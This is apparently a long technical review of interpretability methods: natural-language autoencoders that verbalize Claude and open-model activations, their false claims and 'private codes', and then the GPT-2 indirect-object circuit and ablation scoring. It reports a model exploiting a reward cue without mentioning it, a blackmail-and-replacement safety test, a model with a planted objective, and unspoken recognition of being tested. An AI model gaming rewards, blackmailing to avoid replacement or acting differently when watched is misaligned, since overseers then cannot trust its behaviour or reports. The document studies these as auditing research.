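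Their most convincing evidence comes from interventions. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 settles on a rhyme before it writes the line. The group gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, the verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the old and new texts through the reconstructor, and took the difference $\Delta$ between the two vectors. Then they added it to the real activation at a chosen strength $\alpha$:

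$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some lines came out garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Checking this result doesn't require a language model judge, since anyone can see which word ends the line.

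The word "mouse" was in the edited text, however, so the edit might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number under a system prompt saying that even numbers earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the verbalizer's text and applied the difference as before. This increased the share of odd answers more than a random vector of the same kind did. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

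The researchers also built five tests with known answers. In one, the model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a mark always appears beside the correct option or always beside a wrong one, and the explanation should reveal which. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder went from 83% to 86%. The researchers point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests therefore show that the English explanations preserve information from the activations, but not that the tool finds anything a reader of the text would miss.

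Other evidence has backed up some of the leads from the tool's model-written explanations. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the explanations referred to that language well before the reply began. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without comment. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, supported this.

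The group also gave the tool to an AI agent and asked it to find out why a model with a planted objective misbehaved. The agent could find the root cause without seeing the training data, which had not been reliably possible with earlier tools. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agent's reports using a rubric. Two of the researchers had adjusted the rubric until Claude's grades matched their own on 22 reports.

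### False claims that barely affect the score

Explanations often include claims about the text the model was reading, which are easy to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check these claims for the Opus 4.6 autoencoder. Broad themes were correct more often than names and quotations, and the share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were very noisy. The researchers advise reading explanations for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, and confirming anything important by other means.

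Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, audited a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, one claim at a time. The score there is a cosine rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect reconstruction is 1:

$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h,h)-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}$$

Here $\hat h$ is the rebuilt vector, and the floor is the average cosine with activations from the wrong texts. Dingeto replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative and counted the claim as grounded if $\tilde r$ fell by more than 0.05. Explanations scored 0.84 on average, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. With thresholds of 0.02 and 0.10, the shares were 4.2% and 1.6%.

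In this audit, one language model picked out the claims and another wrote the altered versions, but neither decided the verdicts. The fall in the score is calculated arithmetically from the reconstructor's output. The first model Dingeto tried as the editor often rewrote neighbouring text as well, which made claims look about seven times as important as they were. The editor Dingeto adopted changed only the target claim in 99.3% of cases.

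Dingeto stresses that 2% is a lower bound. In a control, the reconstruction score recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time, so the audit would miss many claims that do matter. The audit also suggests that specific claims matter so little because many of the details are probably not in the activation for the verbalizer to report. Simple linear classifiers could read the general subject from the activation about three times as accurately as specific facts. Paraphrasing the text lowered the reconstruction score only to 0.75, while masking the content words lowered it to 0.04.

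More training may make false claims more common. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated Anthropic's procedure on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the FVE rose. In four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the preceding text. An LLM judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced all these counts. It compared claims only with the source text, so it could have marked a claim as unsupported even if the claim accurately described what the model expected to come next.

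The same explanations were still informative. Another instance of the judge, which saw only the explanation, correctly answered 79% to 86% of classification questions about the hidden text.

The warm start strongly affects how plausible an autoencoder's claims are but barely changes its reconstruction score. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) summarises an experiment in which two researchers warm-started one Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder on ordinary summaries and another on deliberately implausible ones. The final FVEs were 0.70 and 0.68, but an LLM judge rated 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second's. Before reinforcement learning, 21% of the first autoencoder's claims had been rated plausible.

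The plausibility figures, unlike the two FVEs, depended on a judge. A judge that was too strict would probably have been too strict with both autoencoders, so the tenfold gap is more trustworthy than either percentage. The gap also shows that two autoencoders can have nearly the same FVE even when one writes almost nothing believable.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained for one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss of explained variance. Reusing the autoencoder saves a lot of computing, but steady explained variance does not show that the explanations are still as accurate.

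### Private codes

The France and Italy example was invented, but Dingeto produced the same thing in miniature. The experiment used small transformers trained on 120,000 stories made from a template, so every fact in every story was known. Each story gives a name, a place and an object, and later an activity and something the character finds. Dingeto read the activation between the two groups, when the model had not yet seen the last two facts. For one story, the autoencoder's description scored 0.94:

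| Fact | True value | Stated value | Fall in score when altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity (not yet read) | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Thing found (not yet read) | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly on the only true one. "Paint" cannot have described the activation, since the story had not yet mentioned painting, so the word was carrying some other information between the two networks. Dingeto calls these words private codes, and they developed in all five runs of standard training.

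To show that the codes were specific to the verbalizer and its original reconstructor, Dingeto gave the descriptions to an independent reconstructor that had trained without seeing the verbalizer's texts. Altering a coded word affected the score 53% to 89% of the time with the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% of the time with the independent one. True claims still affected the score, so the independent reconstructor was not simply worse. The experiment used no LLM judge because the template supplied the ground truth.

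Paraphrase tests might not expose codes of this kind. If "market" has come to stand for the forest, the reconstructor may well produce much the same activation from a synonym or a French translation of "market". Anthropic's tests kept the original reconstructor, so they are good evidence against codes hidden in spelling or phrasing but weaker evidence against codes made of false statements.

The evidence from larger models is mixed. Denamganaï had an outside model reword the explanations from a released Qwen autoencoder, and the median rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards the description of another conversation. Shuffling the words moved it 15%. The rewording test has the weakness just described, and the outside model came from the same Qwen family, so it may share some of the pair's tendencies. Denamganaï also reports that Audrey Anurin passed explanations from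 one open model's verbalizer to another model's reconstructor. The explanations remained usable, but with a loss equivalent to undoing roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Part of that gain may be specific to each pair, or the loss may come from differences between the models.

### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that no amount of training would fix the test, because a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. They give the example of a description in which a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the list of words alone. The claim about softening bad news, which a safety researcher would care about, could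 then be missing or false without changing the score much.

They contrast this with an earlier Anthropic study of how Claude answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers hypothesized that Claude first represents Texas and then arrives at Austin. They replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about what the feature did, the answer probably would not have changed to Sacramento.

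Descriptive words do influence the reconstructor, since editing "rewarded" to "penalized" changed the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but argue that the score measures how close the words bring the vector to the original, whether or not they describe its role correctly. The evidence about the role in that experiment came from the model's changed behaviour. Their argument shows that a good reconstruction is no reason to believe a description, but not that such descriptions are usually wrong.

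Denamganaï used the reconstructor to test whether explanations that identify the right conversation also get the details right. For each conversation, the reconstructor turned several candidate explanations into vectors, which were compared with the real activation. The verbalizer's own explanation came closer than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It came closer than versions with one claim changed, such as "copyright" for "trademark", only 60.2% of the time over 35 conversations (95% interval 47% to 73%), where guessing would give 50%.

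The geometry makes such a result unsurprising. The rebuilt vector was already about 22 degrees from the true one. Changing one token moved it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to that error. For a move at exactly a right angle, the new error $\theta'$ satisfies

$$\cos\theta' = \cos 22^\circ \times \cos 1.6^\circ$$

which gives about 22.06 degrees. This matches the average increase of 0.06 degrees that Denamganaï measured for the false versions. Substituting another conversation's explanation added nearly 24 degrees.

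A language model wrote the altered versions and an LLM judge confirmed that their meaning had changed, but the winners were chosen by cosine similarity. The test's weak point is its assumption that the verbalizer's original explanations were true. Given the error rates that Lek and colleagues found, some of these explanations were probably wrong about the detail that the altered version changed, which would pull the result towards 50%. The test also covers only claims about the conversation, so it doesn't measure how well the method distinguishes true from false claims about what a model intends.

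### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Claims of that kind matter most when a model may be behaving well because it has recognised a test. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the verbalizer's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

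Nobody can look up what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect the belief and checked whether the explanations changed too. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if a grader found that any of the tokens' explanations mentioned being evaluated. Two of the researchers marked 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

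The researchers first compared tests with real use. The grader flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Next, the researchers steered the model's activations using the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched control prompt. On six evaluations, steering towards awareness raised the measure and steering away lowered it. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several differences were within the noise.

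Šekrst and Geld object that these results show only that some internal state differs between tests and real use. A state that tracked artificial wording or benchmark format would have produced the same pattern. The objection is strong against the first and third comparisons, because rewriting a prompt to be realistic changes its wording and format. It is weaker against the steering experiment, where the vector came from a statement about being tested. But that experiment shows that the verbalizer can report the idea of a test when researchers have put it there, not whether the idea amounts to a belief in an ordinary transcript.

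Anthropic advises using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A figure of 20% does not mean the model believes it is being tested a fifth of the time, and the rule that one of 50 sampled tokens is enough to count is arbitrary. On the blackmail test, the explanations showed awareness of being tested less often than the model's own words did, apparently because the sampled tokens mostly missed the places where the model mentioned a test.

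Šekrst and Geld propose three rules for using such text as evidence. Researchers should test at least a sample of claims about what a state does by intervening on the model. They should report those claims separately from claims that only identify the state. They should also check more when more depends on the answer, and treat the measured rate of false claims about the text as the minimum error rate to expect in claims about the model's processing. The second rule would take almost no extra work. The first is harder to follow for hidden motives, because someone would have to know in advance what behaviour should change when they intervene on the motive.

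### Repairs and harder tests

Dingeto's proposed repair changes the model under study instead of the autoencoder. While the model trains, small linear classifiers read one of its layers and predict chosen facts about the text, such as whether a certain word has occurred. Their error joins the ordinary training loss with a weight $w$:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifiers}}$$

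This keeps the chosen facts easy to read from the activation, so a new, separately trained classifier can check the verbalizer's descriptions of them. On Pythia-160M, this classifier ranked a true claim above a false one about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. With 64 chosen words, any loss in the model's language ability was too small to distinguish from zero.

In the toy stories, the private codes also disappeared. Checking with a classifier doesn't require a language model's judgment, but it covers only facts chosen beforehand. The extra classifiers gave no advantage for words outside the list, and most of their benefit vanished within 250 steps of further training without them.

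Lek and colleagues changed the reward instead. They point out that a reconstructor which must name one vector is rewarded only for getting the average right. If $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit a text $z$, the smallest possible error is

$$2-2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

Suppose the activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A text saying "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do. The error is 2 either way, so the text gets no reward for the information it adds. Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise with the help of the text, so that ruling out directions is rewarded.

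On the three models tested, the new explanations were about as informative as the old ones, and the share of unsupported claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma, and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, an open Swiss model. Most claims were still unsupported, according to the same DeepSeek judge.

Anthropic researchers have tried rewarding accuracy directly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes an autoencoder for the open model Qwen3-8B that received activations from 28 layers and a weighted average of earlier positions. For the last 50 training steps, an LLM judge also rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Claims became considerably more accurate, but when the judge's reward was used throughout training, the explanations became vague and evasive. Because this reward trains the autoencoder to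 satisfy the judge, the same judge's approval of the finished explanations would be poor evidence of their accuracy.

The evaluations are closer to what an auditor needs than reconstruction is. Some test facts that Qwen3-8B seems to represent but cannot report well, such as the native language of someone writing in English. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from the verbalizer's descriptions than from the text, which is evidence that the descriptions add useful information.

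In a harder evaluation, the researchers mark a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and an LLM judge reads the explanation and guesses whether the mark caused the model's mistake. The researchers determine whether it did by removing the mark and seeing if the model changes its choice. Scores on this test improved in the first 100 training steps, but neither longer training nor the new design helped. On two other evaluations, including one about the methods Qwen uses to solve mathematics problems without writing out the steps, scores fell with longer training while reconstruction kept improving.

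## The circuit GPT-2 uses to pick the right name, tested by ablation

The best evidence for the autoencoders' descriptions came from changing a model's activations and observing its output. Researchers who study circuits rely on such interventions throughout. The case they have studied most comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small correctly continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Mary is the indirect object of the second clause, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. The circuit is now so familiar that GPT-5 recited it from memory when Haklay and colleagues asked about it.

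### Twenty-six heads

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random first names, places and objects and letting either name come first. For each sentence they measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. A logit is the score a network gives a token before it converts its scores into probabilities. The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name $e^{3.56} \approx 35$ times as probable as the other. GPT-2 gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

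A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far (Mary, John, John), drop any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. The researchers concluded that 26 heads in seven groups carry out roughly this procedure. The table labels each head as layer.head, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
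| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first "John", which signals the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last word, attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from John |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
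| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9–11 | Mostly copy names if the name movers are missing |

The group found these heads by working backwards from the output, using a technique they call path patching. As in activation patching, they replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but they let the change reach only one chosen later part of the network. If the logit difference fell a lot, the head was sending something useful along that route.

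The researchers then tested whether the name movers copy any name they attend to. They calculated what each would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name occurs twice, or where it first occurred. To separate the two, the researchers built sentences that reversed or scrambled one kind of information without the other, and patched in the heads' outputs from those sentences. The logit differences fitted a simple sum, with a mean error of 7% of the original value:

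$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

$P$ is 1 if the position information is original and −1 if it is reversed. $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 if the information about the name is original, random or reversed. These heads mostly pass on position information. With both kinds reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so GPT-2 preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

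### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run the circuit by itself, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three unrelated names. Write $F(C)$ for the average logit difference of the circuit and $F(M)$ for that of the full model. Their faithfulness criterion is that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. The gap was 0.46, so the share of the model's performance that the circuit keeps is

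$$1 - \frac{0.46}{3.56} = 1 - 0.129 \approx 87\%$$

All the MLP layers kept running in this test, and GPT-2 can't do the task if researchers knock out every MLP layer after the first. The circuit uses only 1.1% of the possible pairs of a head and a token position, but its 26 heads are 18% of GPT-2's 144.

A faithful circuit can still leave out much of what the model uses. Suppose GPT-2 had two identical copies of the machinery, either of which could do the task. One copy alone would be perfectly faithful. The omission shows up if we remove that copy from both the circuit and the model: the circuit is then empty, while the model still works. Completeness therefore requires that, for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit,

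$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)| \text{ is small.}$$

The circuit's 26 heads can be combined into about 67 million sets, so the researchers tested a sample. The gap between the circuit and the full model was small when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads from both. But when they built a set head by head to make the gap as large as they could, it reached 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference. The researchers acknowledge that the circuit is therefore incomplete.

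Minimality requires that the circuit contain nothing idle. For every head $v$ there should be some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)| \text{ is large.}$$

Every head had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold. Later statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) showed that about 20% of the circuit's connections could be removed.

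Faithfulness alone is not enough to judge a circuit. The researchers also scored a naive circuit of 13 heads that left out the backup and negative name movers. Its gap to the full model was only 0.1, smaller than that of the circuit they published. It was easier to show that the naive circuit was incomplete, but the head-by-head search found sets of heads on which both circuits did equally badly.

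The most intuitive test was to repeat "Mary" as well, which should make GPT-2 pick the wrong name more often if it works by avoiding the repeated name. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, GPT-2 ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

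### Three ways to remove one head

All these scores depend on what researchers put in place of the heads they remove. One such head, name mover 9.9, copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

| Ablation | Replacement for the head's output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Does GPT-2 need anything this head writes, including what it writes in every sentence? |
| Mean | Its average over similar sentences with other names | Does GPT-2 need the part of the output that changes from sentence to sentence? |
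| Resampling | Its output on one other sentence | Does the answer change if this head carries the information from that sentence? |

Head 9.9's output may encode both that a name comes next and that the name is Mary. Zero ablation removes both signals. Mean ablation keeps the first, because it is the same in every sentence, and averages out the specific name. Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation partly because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may depend on a head's usual output. Zeroing also gave noisy results.

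Resampling is the most direct test of whether a component carries information relevant to the behaviour. If GPT-2 depends on head 9.9 to supply the name, replacing the head's output with its output from a sentence about other people should make the answer worse. If the answer does not change, GPT-2 did not need this head for anything that differs between the two sentences. Researchers can therefore choose what to test by choosing the second sentence. Causal scrubbing applies the same reasoning to a whole hypothesis about a network.

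Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives an example in which the choice reverses the conclusion. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, answered two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected the 12 neurons whose removal most reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong options. Zeroing them cut that difference by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on rephrased questions and on new ones, so they looked like a circuit for recalling capitals.

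But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical difference of 0.12 from their average on other questions. The model needed this constant signal but used no information from the neurons about any particular capital, which a comparison with random neurons couldn't reveal.

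Resampling has the opposite weakness, since it can't detect a signal that is the same in both sentences. It can also do harm by inserting wrong information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish this harm, which they call spoofing, from deletion, the loss of the information that the component carried. To reduce spoofing, they replace the output of component $A$ with whichever constant does the least damage:

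$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $M_A(x,a)$ is the model's output on input $x$ when the component is fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance from the model's normal output. Any replacement that doesn't depend on the input removes all the information the component carried about that input. If one such replacement does more damage than the best constant, $a^*$, the excess must come from the value inserted. For the median component on the IOI task, the damage under $a^*$ was 11% of that under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. Most of the damage in a typical ablation study may therefore come from the inserted value.

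### How much the score moves

The published figure of 87% is one of many that the same 26 heads can earn. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the circuit while varying one choice at a time:

- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation.
- Removing individual connections between components, which is how Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit, gave much higher scores than removing whole heads. With the token positions specified as well, the median was well over 100%.
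- Scores were higher for sentences that begin with the repeated name, and rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the mean.

The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3 (invented numbers). Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.65/2.05, or 80%. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 188%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that computing the percentages first gave substantially higher scores, and that a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches GPT-2 on average but not on many individual sentences.

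Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". They illustrate this with a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections supplies only the position of each character, which is the same for every text. Zeroing this connection breaks the network, but resampling it from another text changes nothing, so whether it belongs to the correct circuit depends on which ablation the researcher uses.

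This is a good defence of the spread in scores, since different ablations test different things, but it is a weaker defence of a circuit that scores high under only one. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored the published IOI circuit at 0.96 with mean ablation, 0.91 with Li and Janson's best constants and 0.64 with resampling, on a scale where 1 is the full model and 0 is the model with every listed part removed.

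They also checked whether the circuit reproduces GPT-2's mistakes. GPT-2 chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with it 99.1% of the time while reproducing none of its errors. Under mean ablation, the published circuit agreed with GPT-2 on 99.5% of the sentences GPT-2 got right, but on only 15% of those it got wrong. With resampling, these figures were 91% and 41%.

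Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing parts of the circuit. Adding 63 more head-position pairs raised the share of GPT-2's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14% to 75% on new sentences, and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 points. Random additions of the same kind reached 17% to 41%. Some of the missing computation concerned the object being given, which the original account leaves out. In 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, the circuit returned to the right name when the researchers replaced what the added heads had read from the object word, such as "bone", with what they read from "snack". This influence had barely affected the circuit's high faithfulness score because GPT-2 rarely makes mistakes.

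### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads made up for the loss, and they named the eight that contributed most "backup name movers". Because of this compensation, which researchers call self-repair, removing an important component can have a small effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by separating two quantities. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the right token's logit without passing through any later component. If nothing compensated, removing the head would lower the logit by that amount. So, with $\Delta$ for a change caused by the removal,

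$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\,\text{logit} - \Delta\,\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3, an effect called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text. It was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes overshooting so that the model did better without the head.

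At least three things cause this repair. First, some backup heads start copying the name. Second, the negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of a name that earlier components already favour, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are gone. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that this accounted for 39% of the repair on the IOI task. Third, the network rescales its final vector by its length before computing the logits. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may explain about 30% of the repair of direct effects.

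Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found one attention layer compensating for another in models trained without dropout. Whatever causes it, this compensation means that a small effect under ablation is weak evidence that a component does nothing. A researcher who removed only the name movers and looked only at the output would conclude that they hardly matter.

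### Several circuits for one behaviour

Algorithms now do much of the searching for circuits, so researchers can run them many times and compare the results. Li and Subramani (2026) did this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* for six tasks, including IOI and addition, on five models. They wanted to find out whether the same parts recur from one example to the next (consistency) and whether removing a circuit hurts performance on its own task more than on others (specificity).

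For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer, and took the 10% with the largest estimated effects as that example's circuit. The parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task's circuit. The researchers then zeroed each task's circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks.

| Parts of the circuit | Share of an example's circuit found in the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another's |
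|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of large components are consistent mainly because they contain components that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Circuits made of neurons do distinguish the tasks, but few neurons recur, so these circuits hardly describe how the model does a task in general. The circuits also depended heavily on the method of estimating effects. Two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 (the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit), while one method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

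IOI may not be a single task for GPT-2. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence and found that the circuits fell into clusters. In GPT-2, a sentence's cluster depended heavily on the order of the names, and heads received systematically different signals across clusters. In Pythia-160M, the cluster depended on smaller changes in wording. Wang and colleagues' circuit covers both name orders, so it is an average over GPT-2's clusters.

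To find circuits that differ as much as possible, Chen, Jin and colleagues (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026) searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that solves IOI with every other connection zeroed. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing any of the first set. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each gave the right name the higher score 100% of the time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit. After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

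Those 11 alone still solved over 90% of the sentences, and three of them solved 86.7%. The three form a single path from the input, through the first MLP layer and head 10.7, to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of names. The path probably works because the head, with its other inputs zeroed, attends about equally to every word and so lowers a name's logit once for each time the name occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" ends up with the higher logit. This method is much cruder than the 26-head procedure.

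In the intact model, cutting any one of the three connections left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to implement a behaviour. They distinguish this from self-repair because they think the alternatives are already active when the model runs normally.

The evidence for that last point is weaker. A search for connections that solve the task with everything else zeroed can find ways in which GPT-2's parts *could* do the task, whether or not they normally do it that way. The three-connection path looks like an example. The type of ablation also affects how much the circuits differ. Chen and colleagues repeatedly ran ACDC, an older search algorithm, changing only the order in which it considered the heads. Under zeroing, the circuits had only 302 of 6,951 connections in common (4%). Under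 patching, they had 174 of 608 in common (29%), but still differed in most of their connections.

Tests that don't rely on zeroing can also find more than one explanation for the same behaviour. Yavuz patched groups of 12 neurons to make three small models answer with the intermediate step of a riddle, such as "Simba" where the right answer was "Scar", and then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The full group changed the model's preference in 28 riddles, and in 17 of those, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes networks small enough for researchers to list the possible explanations. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations.

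Circuits with different connections can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence like A B C D … A B C and should continue with D. They used tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits looked specialised by frequency, but connections found with rare tokens also helped on common ones, and vice versa. In models above 70 million parameters, the core that most of the circuits shared was enough for at least 99% of their performance. Swapping internal activations between rare-token and common-token inputs also worked.

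To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one requiring copying and the other recall. The tests found the difference in the six models where direct ablation had shown that the rules used different components. A looser way of scoring, which keeps every outgoing connection of a component in the circuit instead of only the selected ones, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and would have hidden the variation between circuits.

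### What is left of "this is the mechanism"

These results weaken the claim that the 26 heads are *the* mechanism by which GPT-2 picks the name. Even if the circuit isn't unique, GPT-2 can do the task with these heads while the others are held at their averages, and reversing the S-inhibition signal reverses the preference. A claim about the computation, such as "GPT-2 avoids the position of the repeated name", is also more robust than a claim about a list of connections, since several lists may carry out the same computation.

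If several circuits can produce a behaviour, finding one with nothing suspicious in it doesn't show that nothing suspicious contributes. In a harmless example from Zhang and colleagues' study, the object word influenced GPT-2's answers although nothing in the published circuit accounted for it. This is a serious limitation for an auditor looking for hidden motives, because ruling them out requires a complete circuit.

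The scores are differences and averages of GPT-2's outputs, so no language model has to judge the results. The 87% is therefore an independent check of whether these heads are enough to do the task under Wang and colleagues' procedure.

People still decide what the check covers. Wang and colleagues chose 15 templates and compared GPT-2's scores for only two names. The right name's average probability was 49%, so the comparison leaves out much of what GPT-2 predicts, and a circuit could score perfectly without explaining why GPT-2 expects a name at all. They also ablated parts of the model by replacing their activity with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, so the ablated parts can still contribute to that expectation.

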